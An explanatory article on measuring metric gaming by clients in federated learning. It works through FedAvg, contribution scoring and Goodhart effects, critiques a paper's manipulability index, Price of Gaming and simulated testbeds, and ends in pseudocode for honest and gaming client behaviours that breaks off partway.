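# Measuring metric gaming in federated learning with simulated scenarios

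## Federated learning, its metrics and the reason to simulate gaming

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with its owners. Each owner, or client, trains the model on its own records and sends only the resulting changes to a central server, which combines the clients' changes. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term with mobile phones in mind, because they hold photos and messages that make good training data but that people would often rather not upload. Hospitals, banks and drug companies have since become interested because privacy law or commercial secrecy keeps them from pooling their records.

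A federation needs a score to tell whether training is going well, and that score may come to affect a client's payment, ranking or access to the finished model. The score usually measures only part of what the model is for, so a client can raise it in ways that do not help the model's users, or that leave them worse off. This is metric gaming, and the harm it does is hard to measure in a working federation. In *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) proposed measuring it in a simulated copy of the system, with some participants programmed to be honest and others to game. The paper was published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026.

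### One round of training

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) gives the typical size of a *cross-silo* federation, whose clients are organisations, as 2 to 100 clients, and that of a *cross-device* federation, whose clients are phones and other gadgets, as up to ten billion. *Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Huang, Huang and Liu, 2022) divides the two kinds in much the same way. A phone will probably take part in a given training task only once, and the server has no identifier for it. A hospital takes part in many rounds under its own name, so a coordinator can track, rank and pay it. Gaming for rewards is therefore probably mainly a cross-silo problem, and Kim and colleagues analyse it in that setting.

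In a hypothetical case, ten hospitals train a shared model that identifies a disease from a scan. The coordinator ranks the hospitals by how much each one improves the model on common diagnoses, and the hospitals split a research grant according to that ranking. Doctors will use the model on all patients, including those with rare diseases.

A round begins when the server sends the hospitals the current model's parameters, a long list of numbers. Each hospital trains the model on its own scans, which it splits into small batches. After each batch, it adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the model's errors on that batch. It goes through all its scans one or more times, then sends the server the changed parameters but not the scans.

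The server now has to make one model out of ten. The standard rule, Federated Averaging or FedAvg, comes from McMahan and colleagues and takes an average in which each client counts in proportion to its number of examples:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

Here $w_{t+1}^{k}$ is the parameter list that client $k$ sends back, $n_k$ is the number of examples it trained on, and $n$ is the total over all $K$ clients. Suppose only three hospitals report, with 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 scans. Their weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If a parameter stood at 2.00 and the hospitals return 2.10, 2.40 and 1.50, its new value is 1.26 + 0.72 + 0.15 = 2.13. The smallest hospital's change of −0.50 was the largest of the three, but its low weight meant that it reduced the new value by only 0.05.

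It isn't obvious that averaging the parameters of neural networks should give a working network. McMahan and colleagues tested this with pairs of digit-recognition networks, training each network on its own 600 images. Averaging two networks that had started from different random parameters gave a bad model, but when both had started from the same parameters, the average had a lower error on the full training set than either network alone. In federated learning, the broadcast gives every client the same starting parameters in each round.

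Avent and colleagues end their template of a round with the updated model, but Kim and colleagues continue past that point because the incentives come in afterwards. The server scores the new model on its own examples. This score is for the shared model and doesn't rank the clients, so the coordinator also needs a rule for splitting the credit. One simple rule is leave-one-out, which *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (Pejo, Biczok and colleagues, 2025) describes along with more elaborate ones. The coordinator computes the average with everyone's update, computes it again without hospital A's, and credits A with the difference in score. If the model gets 90% of the common diagnoses right with A's update and 89% without it, A earns one point. Pejo and colleagues give MELLODDY, a drug-discovery project among competing pharmaceutical companies, as an example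 of a real federation where a fair split matters a good deal. At the end of the round, the coordinator hands out the rewards, audits as many clients as its budget allows, and penalises those it catches breaking the rules.

### Why the score is only a proxy

Kim and colleagues distinguish the update that a client computes from the update that it reports. The two may be identical, or the client may add noise to protect its privacy or report an update chosen for its effect on the score. The server receives only the reported update. Because the federation exists to keep data private, the server cannot open a hospital's archive to check whether the training covered all the scans. In plain FedAvg, the server also relies on the hospital for $n_k$, which sets the hospital's weight in the average. Some federations use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum of the updates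 to the server, so simple leave-one-out scoring no longer works.

So the coordinator judges by what it can compute, which is performance on a test set. The test set is finite, often public, and limited to what someone managed to collect and label. For the hospitals, that means common diagnoses, since a rare disease may yield only a handful of labelled scans. The coordinator cares about what Kim and colleagues call welfare, which is how well the model does on the patients it will be used on, by whatever standard the designer sets. The public score is a proxy for welfare, and it may be a decent one as long as every hospital trains honestly on all its data, because a model that improves at reading scans in general is likely to improve on both common and rare diseases.

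Goodhart's observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target applies here. The common-diagnosis score was informative because the hospitals were training for all diagnoses. If they are paid for the score, some may start training for it instead. A hospital could drop its rare cases before local training. Its update would then push the shared model only towards telling common diseases apart, but would contain nothing the server could show to be false. The score may well go up while patients with rare diseases get wrong answers.

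A score that measures only part of a client's contribution can mislead even when nobody games it. *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2026) compared how clients rank on performance, fairness and robustness, and reports that the rankings shift dramatically with the choice of metric. It warns that rewarding accuracy alone may penalise the clients that make the model trustworthy. Suppose hospital B treats many rare diseases, and the model gets 90% of common diagnoses right with B's update and 90.5% without it, because B's unusual cases pull the parameters away from the common ones. Leave-one-out scoring then takes half a point from B for supplying cases that no other hospital has. Even without bad intentions, B could notice that leaving out those cases would improve its rank.

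### What counts as gaming

Kim and colleagues define a gaming deviation as a change in one client's behaviour, with all other clients' behaviour unchanged, that raises the metric while welfare stays level or falls. The hospital that drops its rare cases is gaming only if doing so raises the metric without improving welfare, whatever its motive. This narrow definition is useful because several other things that clients do can leave similar traces at the server.

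In traditional poisoning, an attacker tries to damage the model by tampering with its own local data or with the update it sends. For example, a participant might relabel tumours as healthy tissue so that the shared model learns to miss them. A high score benefits this participant only by helping to hide the attack. Poisoning and gaming can overlap, however. Pejo and colleagues study clients that use a technique from the poisoning literature, tampering with their updates, to raise their own contribution scores while leaving the model largely intact. If the metric is the client's own score, this fits the definition of gaming because the client gets more reward without improving the model.

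A free-rider wants the finished model and, as Fraboni, Vidal and Lorenzi (2020) describe in *Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning*, pretends to take part without contributing any data. The easiest way to do this is to send back the broadcast model unchanged. In the arithmetic above, the smallest hospital would return 2.00 instead of 1.50, and the average would be 2.18. This moves the average slightly towards last round's model, but the free-rider isn't trying to change the metric and hopes that nobody notices. Lin, Du and Liu (2019), in *Free-riders in Federated Learning*, point out that the promise of a reward gives even a client with no data a reason to make up updates. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, a 2025 survey, lists privacy worries and a shortage of computing power as further motives.

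An honest specialist is hard to distinguish from a client that withholds data. McMahan and colleagues assumed from the start that one client's data would not represent the whole population. A heart clinic that has never scanned a rare lung disease trains on everything it holds, but its update carries no information about rare lung diseases. A general hospital that removes its rare lung scans from its training data sends an update with the same gap. A detector that flags lopsided updates would flag both, because they differ only in the scans the hospital left out, and the server cannot search the hospital's archive.

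### Why measure it in a copy

Someone investigating a live federation would want to know which hospitals gamed and how the model would have turned out if they hadn't. They can't tell who gamed from the updates, as the heart clinic example shows. The federation has also trained only one model, with whatever gaming took place, so there is no gaming-free model to compare it with. If accuracy on rare diseases falls in the spring, the cause could be gaming, a new make of scanner, or a change in who fell ill.

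Even more ordinary comparisons are often impossible. For *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice* (2025), Kuo, Yadav and Smith interviewed 21 people with experience of cross-silo projects. One, a platform developer, said that client organisations commonly want to see the federated model perform as well as a model trained on pooled data. Often nobody can train the pooled model, because the law forbids combining the data.

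The investigator could instead ask a few hospitals to game the metric on purpose and observe the results. If the resulting model reached the clinics, patients would suffer the consequences. The model need not reach them. Avent and colleagues stress that in cross-device systems a model makes no live predictions during training, and that users receive it only after quality checks and a staged rollout. But a training run with scripted gamers and a model that nobody will release is already a testbed rather than the live system, so the investigator may as well build it as one.

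Kim and colleagues do this deliberately in their scenario-based estimation. The investigator fixes the data and the rules, then writes one program for an honest client, which trains on all its local data, and one or more for a gaming client, which trains for the public score. The simulation is run once with only honest clients and once with some gaming clients mixed in. Comparing the runs gives the changes in score and welfare, from which Kim and colleagues compute indices such as the Price of Gaming, the share of welfare lost. They tested the method on a small image-classification task with 30 clients, 30% of which discarded the classes that the public score left out, roughly a small version of the hospital case.

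In a simulation, the investigator knows which participants game the metric, having written their programs. An all-honest run provides the comparison that a real federation lacks, and no patient is affected by the outcome. Simulation is already familiar in the field. Avent and colleagues list it as an optional early stage in which engineers try out model designs on substitute data, and two platform developers interviewed by Kuo and colleagues discussed "sandboxes", isolated environments where practitioners can run code against mock data. Kim and colleagues add participants who behave badly because the rules reward it.

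The simulation takes the number of gamers as an input, so it cannot measure how common gaming is. A scenario can show what would happen if 30% of the hospitals dropped their rare cases under a given set of rules, but not how many hospitals actually do so, if any. There is some reason to think the real figure is low at present. Everyone Kuo and colleagues interviewed described projects that run within established relationships and under legal contracts, and every deployment had a single trusted coordinator. They conclude that the incentives in such systems differ fundamentally from those in the academic literature. However, a contract mostly lets the other parties retaliate after they catch a breach, and a hospital that quietly leaves out its rare scans is hard to catch.

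## What the scenarios are meant to measure

Every run of a simulated federation gives a value for the public metric, $M$, and a value for welfare, $W$. Both depend on the *profile*, written $\sigma$, which is the list of how each client behaves. To isolate one client's effect, Kim and colleagues switch client $i$ to some other behaviour $\sigma_i'$, leave everyone else's behaviour $\sigma_{-i}$ as it was, and take the differences:

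$$\Delta M_i = M(\sigma_i', \sigma_{-i}) - M(\sigma), \qquad \Delta W_i = W(\sigma_i', \sigma_{-i}) - W(\sigma)$$

Suppose that the ten hospitals, all honest, train a model that gets 90% of common diagnoses and 60% of rare ones right, and that the designer has chosen accuracy on rare ones as welfare. Hospital A then drops its rare scans, and the figures become 91% and 58%. So $\Delta M$ is +0.01 and $\Delta W$ is −0.02. In this notation, a gaming deviation is a switch with

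$$\Delta M_i > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \Delta W_i \le 0$$

and hospital A's switch meets both conditions. If accuracy on rare diagnoses had crept up to 60.1% instead, the switch would not count as gaming, even though nearly all of the improvement was in the score.

This definition considers only one client's move at a time, so it misses schemes that need several participants. If Hospital A has too few scans to affect the score by itself, its $\Delta M$ is zero, even though five hospitals that drop their rare scans together could raise the score by two points. Kim and colleagues measure joint action separately, with the Price of Cooperation.

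### The manipulability index

The manipulability index is meant to describe a whole set of rules by the worst deviation those rules leave open. Kim and colleagues write $\pi$ for the rules on evaluation, disclosure, rewards and audits, and define

$$\mathcal{M}(\pi) = \sup_{\sigma \in \Sigma^{\text{ref}}} \; \sup_{i} \; \sup_{\sigma_i'} \; \frac{[\Delta M_i]_+}{[\Delta W_i]_+ + \varepsilon}$$

The supremum, sup, is in effect the largest value. The brackets $[x]_+$ leave a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. $\Sigma^{\text{ref}}$ is the reference class, the behaviour the investigator treats as feasible, and works like a threat model in computer security. The small positive constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero.

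The idea seems to be that honest work raises the metric and welfare together, which keeps the ratio small, while gaming raises only the metric. However, the formula doesn't compute the metric gain per unit of welfare *loss*, which is how Kim and colleagues' introduction describes the index. Any gaming deviation has $\Delta W \le 0$, so $[\Delta W]_+$ is zero and the ratio is $\Delta M / \varepsilon$. In their image-classification experiment, gaming by nine of the 30 clients raised the public metric by 0.104. If a single client could achieve the same gain, the index would be at least 10.4 with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and at least 104 with $\varepsilon = 0.001$. These bounds would be the same whether welfare fell by 0.036, as it did in the experiment, or by ten times as much.

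The ratios for some hypothetical deviations show what this does to comparisons:

| Deviation | $\Delta M$ | $\Delta W$ | Ratio at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ | Ratio at $\varepsilon = 0.001$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming with modest harm | +0.104 | −0.036 | 10.4 | 104 |
| Gaming with severe harm | +0.104 | −0.360 | 10.4 | 104 |
| Gaming with a small metric gain | +0.020 | −0.050 | 2.0 | 20 |
| Lopsided improvement | +0.060 | +0.010 | 3.0 | 5.5 |
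| Even improvement | +0.020 | +0.020 | 0.67 | 0.95 |

One set of rules might leave open only the gaming deviation with a small metric gain, and another only the lopsided improvement. The second set allows no gaming, yet at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ it gets the worse index, 3.0 against 2.0. At $\varepsilon = 0.001$ the order reverses. An investigator who chooses $\varepsilon$ can therefore determine which set scores better, probably without noticing.

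Dividing by the welfare loss, as the introduction's wording suggests, would be worse because it would make the more damaging client look safer. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the deviation with modest harm would score 0.104/0.046, or about 2.3, and the one with severe harm would score 0.104/0.37, or about 0.28.

Random variation between simulation runs can also distort the ratio. At $\varepsilon = 0.001$, a deviation that raises the metric by 0.104 and has no real effect on welfare has a ratio of 104. If chance makes the measured welfare change +0.01, the ratio drops to 9.5.

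Kim and colleagues also prove that if a rule's index is zero, the reference class contains no gaming deviation. In their proof, the largest ratio is zero, so every ratio is zero. The denominators are all positive, so every numerator must be zero, which means that no deviation raises the metric. They conclude that any deviation that raises the metric must also raise welfare, but this holds vacuously, because there are no such deviations.

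An index of zero therefore means that no client can raise the score, whether by gaming or by honest improvement. If the reference class includes a profile in which hospital B trains carelessly, and B could raise the score by training properly, the index is above zero. A coordinator could bring the index to zero by giving every model the same score. An index of zero is more interesting when the reference class contains only the all-honest profile, because it then means that honest training already earns the best score any client can reach. That would be an excellent property, but a metric that leaves out rare diseases is unlikely to have it.

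It is safer to report the pair $(\Delta M, \Delta W)$ for each deviation, with its spread across repeated runs. The pairs need no $\varepsilon$ and preserve the size of the harm, and a plot of them shows which deviations raise the metric while lowering welfare. They also show which deviations the investigator tried. The index is a supremum over all feasible behaviour, whereas a simulation might test three or four scripts, so the largest ratio it finds is only a lower bound on the index. The pairs won't always rank two sets of rules, because someone still has to decide how much harm to patients outweighs how much distortion of the score, which the index doesn't settle either.

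An earlier version of Kim and colleagues' paper defined the index without $\varepsilon$, as the largest gain in reward, net of costs, that a client can get from a change that doesn't raise welfare. If dropping its rare scans brings hospital A an extra €10,000 of grant money and costs it €2,000 in staff time, the net gain is €8,000. The index excludes honest improvements, and a value of zero means that a client gains nothing by gaming. It still doesn't measure the size of the harm, and the paper's text again doesn't match the formula. The text describes gains made without worsening welfare, while the formula requires that welfare not improve. Even so, this definition comes closer to what a coordinator would want to know.

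### The Price of Gaming

The size of the harm does enter the Price of Gaming, the share of honest welfare that gaming destroys:

$$\text{PoG}(\pi) = \frac{W(\sigma^{\text{align}}) - W(\sigma^{\text{game}})}{W(\sigma^{\text{align}})}$$

Here $\sigma^{\text{align}}$ is the profile in which everyone is honest. If accuracy on rare diagnoses is 0.60 under that profile and 0.45 when several hospitals game the metric, the Price of Gaming is 0.15/0.60, or 25%.

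Formally, $\sigma^{\text{game}}$ is a gaming *equilibrium*, a profile in which some clients game and none would do better for itself by switching, given what the others do. If there are several such equilibria, $\text{PoG}^{\max}$ uses the one with the greatest loss. Yoon, Choudhury and Loizou (2025), in *Multiplayer Federated Learning*, also treat clients as rational players with their own objectives and aim to reach an equilibrium among them. Phillips, Shao and colleagues, in *One for One, or All for All*, distinguish a stable equilibrium, in which no client wants to change its own contribution unilaterally, from an envy-free one, in which no client would swap its data-collection burden with another's. A hospital that supplies 5,000 scans might be unable to supply fewer without ruining the model it needs, and still envy a neighbour that supplies 1,000.

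Scripted clients game the metric whether or not it is in their interest, so a simulation that uses them measures the loss at the gaming share the investigator chose, not the loss at equilibrium. If the rewards would tempt 80% of hospitals to game, a run in which 30% do so probably understates the equilibrium loss. If audits would make gaming unprofitable, the equilibrium loss may be zero even if the simulated loss is large. Reports should therefore always state the gaming share alongside the estimated loss.

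The Price of Gaming also depends on the honest baseline. Suppose noise added to protect privacy lowers honest welfare from 0.90 to 0.85, and gaming lowers it further to 0.80. The Price of Gaming is 5.9% against the honest run with noise and 11.1% against the honest run without it. Half of the larger loss comes from the privacy noise. Kim and colleagues use a fixed noise-free baseline in one experiment and a matched baseline in another, so the percentages from the two experiments are not directly comparable.

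The formula can be applied correctly with different zero points for the welfare scale, and even this choice changes the result. For example, if a model has to choose between two equally common diagnoses, guessing gets half of them right. A fall in accuracy from 0.90 to 0.80 is a loss of 11.1% if the scale starts at zero accuracy, but 25% if it starts at the accuracy of guessing, because the model's advantage over guessing falls from 0.40 to 0.30.

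The Price of Gaming can also be negative. A theorem in the earlier version of the paper puts it between 0 and 1, but only in a model that counts any welfare gain as a loss of zero. In one of the later experiments it was about −0.32, because the model did better with attackers than without them. Kim and colleagues argue that a negative value doesn't mean gaming is beneficial, and that the baseline may have been poor. This is plausible, since a defence that throws away honest clients' updates could leave even an all-honest federation with a bad model. So the baseline, $W(\sigma^{\text{align}})$, isn't necessarily the best the federation could achieve.

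### Whose welfare counts

So far, welfare in the hospital example has meant accuracy on rare diagnoses, but a different designer could reasonably choose accuracy over all patients. Suppose that 95% of patients have common diseases, and that gaming by several hospitals raises accuracy on them from 0.90 to 0.93 while accuracy on rare ones falls from 0.60 to 0.45. Overall accuracy then rises from 0.885 to 0.906. By this definition the gaming increased welfare, and a single hospital's switch that produced the same changes wouldn't count as a gaming deviation. Similarly, in Kim and colleagues' image experiment, overall accuracy rose slightly while accuracy on the classes they had chosen to measure welfare fell.

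Their remedy is to compute a separate Price of Gaming for each group $g$ of patients, clients or objectives:

$$\text{PoG}^{(g)}(\pi) = \frac{W^{(g)}(\sigma^{\text{align}}) - W^{(g)}(\sigma^{\text{game}})}{W^{(g)}(\sigma^{\text{align}})}$$

and to monitor both the average and the worst value. Alternatively, the designer can build a concern for fairness into a single welfare function. One option that Kim and colleagues sketch is to use the welfare of the worst-off group. Another subtracts a penalty from average welfare in proportion to the gap between the best and worst groups. Applied to the hospital figures, with a penalty of half the gap, the options give:

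| Definition of welfare | Honest | With gaming | Price of Gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 0.885 | 0.906 | −2.4% |
| Common diagnoses only | 0.900 | 0.930 | −3.3% |
| Rare diagnoses only | 0.600 | 0.450 | 25.0% |
| Worst-off group | 0.600 | 0.450 | 25.0% |
| All patients, minus half the gap | 0.735 | 0.666 | 9.4% |

Kim and colleagues also mention a welfare function that assigns very low or undefined welfare to any model that breaks a fairness constraint. This may suit a regulator, but a percentage loss means little if one of the two welfare values is undefined.

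The welfare of the worst-off group and the worst group-wise loss are different measures, although they agree in the table. Suppose gaming leaves accuracy on rare diagnoses at 0.60 and lowers accuracy on common ones from 0.90 to 0.70. A Price of Gaming based on the welfare of the worst-off group is zero, because accuracy on rare diagnoses has not changed, but the worst group-wise loss is 22%, the relative fall in accuracy on common diagnoses. Since a simulation can compute accuracy for every group labelled in its test data, there is little reason to report only one figure.

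### From the index to the price

A coordinator might hope that rules with a lower manipulability index also have a lower Price of Gaming. Kim and colleagues offer a proposition to that effect. It compares rules $\pi$ with rules $\pi'$ whose honest runs have about the same welfare. If $\mathcal{M}(\pi') \le \mathcal{M}(\pi)$, they conclude that

$$\text{PoG}^{\max}(\pi') \le \text{PoG}^{\max}(\pi) + \Delta$$

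where $\Delta$ is a residual for the differences between the two settings.

The proof assumes that the sets of feasible behaviour are compact (roughly, closed and bounded) and that the metric and welfare change continuously near the honest profile. It also assumes a stable choice of equilibrium, meaning that a small shift in behaviour moves the equilibrium the clients settle into by no more than a proportionate amount. This is a strong assumption, and it fails near the tipping points in Kim and colleagues' own model of participation, where a small shock can send a federation from nearly full participation towards collapse. Finally, the proof assumes that the metric gain on offer limits the distance between honest behaviour and the gaming equilibrium.

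Given all this, it arrives at a ceiling:

$$\text{PoG}^{\max}(\pi) \le c\,\mathcal{M}(\pi), \qquad c = \frac{L\,(A + \varepsilon)}{W(\sigma^{\text{align}})}$$

$L$ limits how much welfare can fall for a given metric gain, and $A$ is the largest welfare gain any one client could still produce by changing its behaviour. The problem with $\varepsilon$ recurs here. Suppose $L = 1$, $A = 0.01$, honest welfare is 0.9, and the gaming deviation that sets the index raises the metric by 0.104. The ceiling on the loss is then 23% at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and 127% at $\varepsilon = 0.001$. Accuracy can't fall by more than 100%, so the higher ceiling is uninformative.

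The last step of the proof then treats the ceiling for $\pi$ as if it were the actual Price of Gaming. Kim and colleagues set $\Delta = (c' - c)\,\mathcal{M}(\pi)$, where $c'$ is the constant for the new rules, so $\Delta$ is zero when the constants are equal. Suppose both constants are 0.01 and the new rules cut the index from 10 to 8. The ceilings are then 10% and 8%, but the actual Price of Gaming could be 2% under the old rules and 6% under the new ones, since both values lie below their ceilings. The loss would triple even though the index fell and $\Delta$ was zero. For the inequality to follow, $\Delta$ would also have to include the unknown gap between the old rules' ceiling and their actual loss, which is eight percentage points in this example. The argument does support the claim that lowering the index lowers the ceiling, provided that the constants stay about the same.

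The earlier version of the paper contains a model simple enough to compute both quantities, using the reward-based index. In a stripped-down case, a client has two dials, $z_1$ and $z_2$. Welfare changes by $z_1$, and the client's net gain is

$$G = r_1 z_1 + r_2 z_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}(z_1^2 + z_2^2)$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rewards for turning each dial. With rewards of 3 and 4, the best change that doesn't raise welfare is to leave the first dial alone and set the second to 4. The index is 16 − 8 = 8, and the welfare loss is zero. If the reward on the first dial is −3 instead, the client does best by setting the dials to −3 and 4. The index rises to 12.5 and welfare falls by 3, which is a Price of Gaming of 3% if honest welfare was 100.

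So the index can be clearly positive even when there is no loss. If a client facing rewards of 3 and 4 could choose freely, it would also turn the first dial up to 3, and welfare would rise. A positive index in this model shows that some gaming would benefit the client, but the client may have a better option that also helps the patients.

### The Price of Cooperation

For joint action, Kim and colleagues compare welfare before and after a group of clients coordinates:

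$$\text{PoC} = \frac{W(\sigma^{\text{coop}}) - W(\sigma^{\text{base}})}{W(\sigma^{\text{base}})}$$

If several hospitals agree on a common guide for labelling rare diseases, and accuracy on those diseases rises from 0.60 to 0.63, the Price of Cooperation is +5%. If they agree to drop their rare scans and accuracy falls from 0.60 to 0.45, it is −25%. Despite the name, a positive value is a gain. The Price of Gaming has the opposite sign, so it would be +25% for the same fall. Kim and colleagues call cooperation benign when the Price of Cooperation is positive and harmful when it is negative.

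That verdict depends on the baseline. Suppose gaming has already pushed accuracy on rare diseases down to 0.45, and an agreement among some of the hospitals brings it back to 0.54. The Price of Cooperation is +20%, which looks good, but the model is still 10% worse than under honest training. Any report of the Price of Cooperation therefore needs to state whether the baseline was honest or already gamed.

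### Comparison with the Price of Anarchy

These names recall the *Price of Anarchy*, a standard measure in game theory of how much worse off a group is when its members act in their own interest. It is the cost of the worst stable outcome divided by the cost of the best possible outcome. Donahue and Kleinberg, in *Optimality and Stability in Federated Learning*, applied it to the choice of training partners. Each player wants an accurate estimate for its own population and can join a group that averages its members' estimates. The total cost is the sum of the players' expected errors, each weighted by that player's number of data points. An arrangement is stable if no player wants to move to a group whose members would all accept that player.

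In one of Donahue and Kleinberg's examples, players a, b and c have 1, 8 and 15 data points. The arrangement with the lowest total cost, 21.778, puts a with b and leaves c alone. But a leaves b to join c, because this lowers a's error from 2.691 to 2.382 and c's from 0.667 to 0.633. The new arrangement is the only stable one, and its total cost is 21.875. The Price of Anarchy is therefore 21.875/21.778, or 1.0045, so self-interest raises the total cost by only about 0.45%. Donahue and Kleinberg prove that the ratio never exceeds 9 in their model.

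The loss in this model comes entirely from players' choices of partners, so a federation of perfectly honest clients can have a Price of Anarchy above 1. The model has no public metric, and nobody in it misreports anything. The Price of Anarchy is never less than 1 because it compares outcomes with the optimum. The Price of Gaming compares them with honest behaviour, which may itself be improvable, so it can be negative.

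Using the optimum as the benchmark for gaming would remove the negative values, but it would require finding the optimum. Donahue and Kleinberg do this efficiently in their model by starting with everyone alone, adding players to a single group from smallest to largest, and stopping when the next player would be worse off joining. A similar shortcut is unlikely to exist for a federation that trains neural networks, while an all-honest run is easy to simulate.

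Donahue and Kleinberg also caution that an arrangement is optimal only for a chosen objective and can still be unfair. In their example, the total cost weights errors by data points, so c's error counts fifteen times as much as a's. Training all three players together would raise the total to 21.917, less than 1% above the minimum, but reduce a's error from 2.691 to 1.834. A designer who cared most about the worst-off player would choose that arrangement.

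## Building the testbed and writing the aligned, gaming and cooperative behaviours

An investigator can build the testbed as a *simulator* or a *sandbox*. A simulator replaces model training with equations. For example, one formula might calculate accuracy on rare diagnoses from how many hospitals take part and how many of those game the metric. A sandbox runs the real training code, isolated from the live system, and the investigator measures accuracy on a test set.

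A simulated run takes a fraction of a second, so the investigator can try hundreds of combinations of rewards, audits and penalties. But the investigator also has to specify how much harm gaming does. If the formula subtracts half a point from accuracy on rare diagnoses for each gaming hospital, three of them will lower it by 1.5 points, and more runs can't show whether half a point was right. In a sandbox, the investigator specifies only what the gaming hospital does, such as leaving out its rare scans, and the training determines what happens to accuracy. The investigator might find, unexpectedly, that accuracy on rare diagnoses barely changes because the honest hospitals supply enough rare scans between them.

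A sandbox could help calibrate a simulator. Sandbox runs with 10%, 20% and 40% of hospitals gaming would give three points on a curve, which the simulator could then use to cover many more sets of rules. Kim and colleagues built one testbed of each kind but evidently didn't calibrate one to the other, since with 30% of clients gaming in both, welfare falls by about 66% in their simulator and by 4% in their sandbox.

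### The simulator

The simulator has a fixed population of clients, 30% of them gaming types, and no client changes type. In each round, a client takes part if it expects to get more than its own threshold, such as what its staff could earn on other work. Gaming clients that take part concentrate on the data that the public score over-represents, and may also alter their updates to raise the score. The server penalises clients in proportion to a violation score. Because types are fixed, a harsher penalty can make a gaming client leave but can't make it honest.

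The earlier version of the paper prints one rule for participation. If a share $p$ of clients takes part in this round, the share in the next round is

$$T(p) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(2.4p - 1.2)/0.08}}$$

The 2.4 sets how much more attractive the federation becomes as others join, and the 0.08 sets how widely the clients' outside options vary. If participation starts at 55%, it rises to 82% in the next round and nearly 100% in the one after. If it starts at 45%, it falls to 18% and then to almost nothing. This formula is the one to use for rebuilding the model, because the general definition given a page later sets the share of clients that stay equal to the share whose outside option is *better* than staying.

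Kim and colleagues don't give the formulas for welfare and the public metric, but the simulator most likely computes both from participation, with each honest participant adding the same amount. In the all-honest run, welfare, the metric and the participation rate (the share of clients present) all average 0.952. If the simulator trained a model, the model's accuracy on two different sets of data would be unlikely to match the participation rate to three decimal places.

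The gaming runs fit a similarly simple pattern. In five of them, the weight $\rho$ on the public part of the score varies from 0.2 to 1, and the rest of the score comes from private tests. Writing $x$ for the participation rate, all five results satisfy

$$M \approx W + 0.086\,\rho\,x$$

to within about 0.001, and welfare is always about 0.51 times participation. Gaming seems to add a fixed bonus to the public part of the score for every participant. This agrees with the paper's verbal description, in which Kim and colleagues explain that they chose the metric so that gaming could move it without a proportionate change in welfare.

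The simulator therefore can't provide evidence that gaming makes score and welfare diverge, because its designers built in that divergence. It can show how participation and penalties might develop if the divergence exists. It is also badly suited to studying *which* participants leave. If welfare depends on the number of participants, losing the only hospital that treats a rare disease reduces welfare no more than losing any other honest hospital.

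### The Fashion-MNIST federation

For the sandbox, Kim and colleagues used Fashion-MNIST, a public dataset of small greyscale images of clothing, with 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. The public score is accuracy on the head classes, 0 to 4 (T-shirts, trousers, pullovers, dresses and coats). Welfare is accuracy on the tail classes, 5 to 9 (sandals, shirts, trainers, bags and ankle boots).

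They divided each class into 30 roughly equal parts and distributed them so that all 30 clients held images of every class, in slightly different proportions. As a result, no honest specialists like the heart clinic complicate the comparison. The shared model is a small neural network with two convolutional layers, which detect local patterns in an image, and a final layer that chooses the class. Every client takes part in all 40 rounds.

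The all-honest run and the gaming run use the same random seeds. The nine gamers, chosen at random, discard or heavily down-weight their tail images in every round.

Training without sandals and shirts probably helps the model recognise coats because the shirts are missing. Shirts look much like T-shirts, pullovers and coats in small grey images, so a model that has learned about shirts sometimes mistakes a coat for one. A client that trains without shirts pushes the shared model away from answering "shirt", which removes many of these mistakes but leaves actual shirts misclassified. If this is right, the size of the effect depends heavily on which classes are in the tail. Kim and colleagues swapped some classes between head and tail and observed similar behaviour, but they give no figures.

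Two details of the gaming script are unclear, and both would change the result. The first is how many examples a gaming client reports, which sets its weight in the average. If every client holds about 2,000 images, half of them from the tail, a gaming client that discards its tail images trains on 1,000. If the nine gaming clients each report 1,000, they get 9,000 out of 51,000, or 18% of the weight. If they each report 2,000, they get 30%. A client gaming a score would presumably report 2,000, and plain Federated Averaging doesn't prevent this.

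The paper is also unclear about whether the gamers train on the public validation images, which the server uses to compute the score. The main text describes them as overfitting to these images, while the appendix describes clients that train on their own head images and only implicitly optimise for the public score. The results fit the main text better. Fashion-MNIST's test set has equal numbers of each class, so overall test accuracy is the average of head and tail accuracy, and head accuracy on unseen images can be calculated from the other two. It is 0.856 in the honest run and 0.914 in the gaming run, a gain of 0.058. On the public images the gain is 0.104. Nearly half of the improvement in the public score therefore doesn't carry over to unseen images of the same classes, as one would expect if the gamers had trained on the public images.

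Kim and colleagues also built a larger sandbox from FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, with digits as the head and letters as the tail. It has 32 clients, 12 of which take part in each of 100 rounds. From round five onwards, the misbehaving clients follow one of two attack scripts. One poisons the shared model, and the other implants a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model give an answer the attacker chose. Kim and colleagues tried each attack against two defences. None of the four combinations produced a rising public score with falling welfare, so these scripts are useful for comparing defences but don't produce gaming in the paper's sense.

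### Writing the honest and gaming clients

Writing one program for a client's round and varying its parts helps ensure that a gaming client differs from an honest one only where the investigator intends. Four decisions are enough for the behaviours here: whether to join, which examples to train on, whether to alter the result, and what dataset size to claim.

```
client_round(model, previous_model, data, public_set):
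    if not join():  return nothing
    examples = choose(data, public_set)
    trained  = train(model, examples)
    return alter(trained, model, previous_model), claim()

HONEST
    join    expected reward minus cost exceeds outside option
    choose  all of data
    alter   no change
    claim   number of examples in data

DROP UNREWARDED DATA        (otherwise as HONEST)
    choose  examples in data whose class the public score covers

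FIT THE PUBLIC SET          (otherwise as HONEST)
    choose  all of data, plus k copies of public_set

SELECTIVE PARTICIPATION     (otherwise as HONEST)
    join    as HONEST, but never in the last 10 rounds

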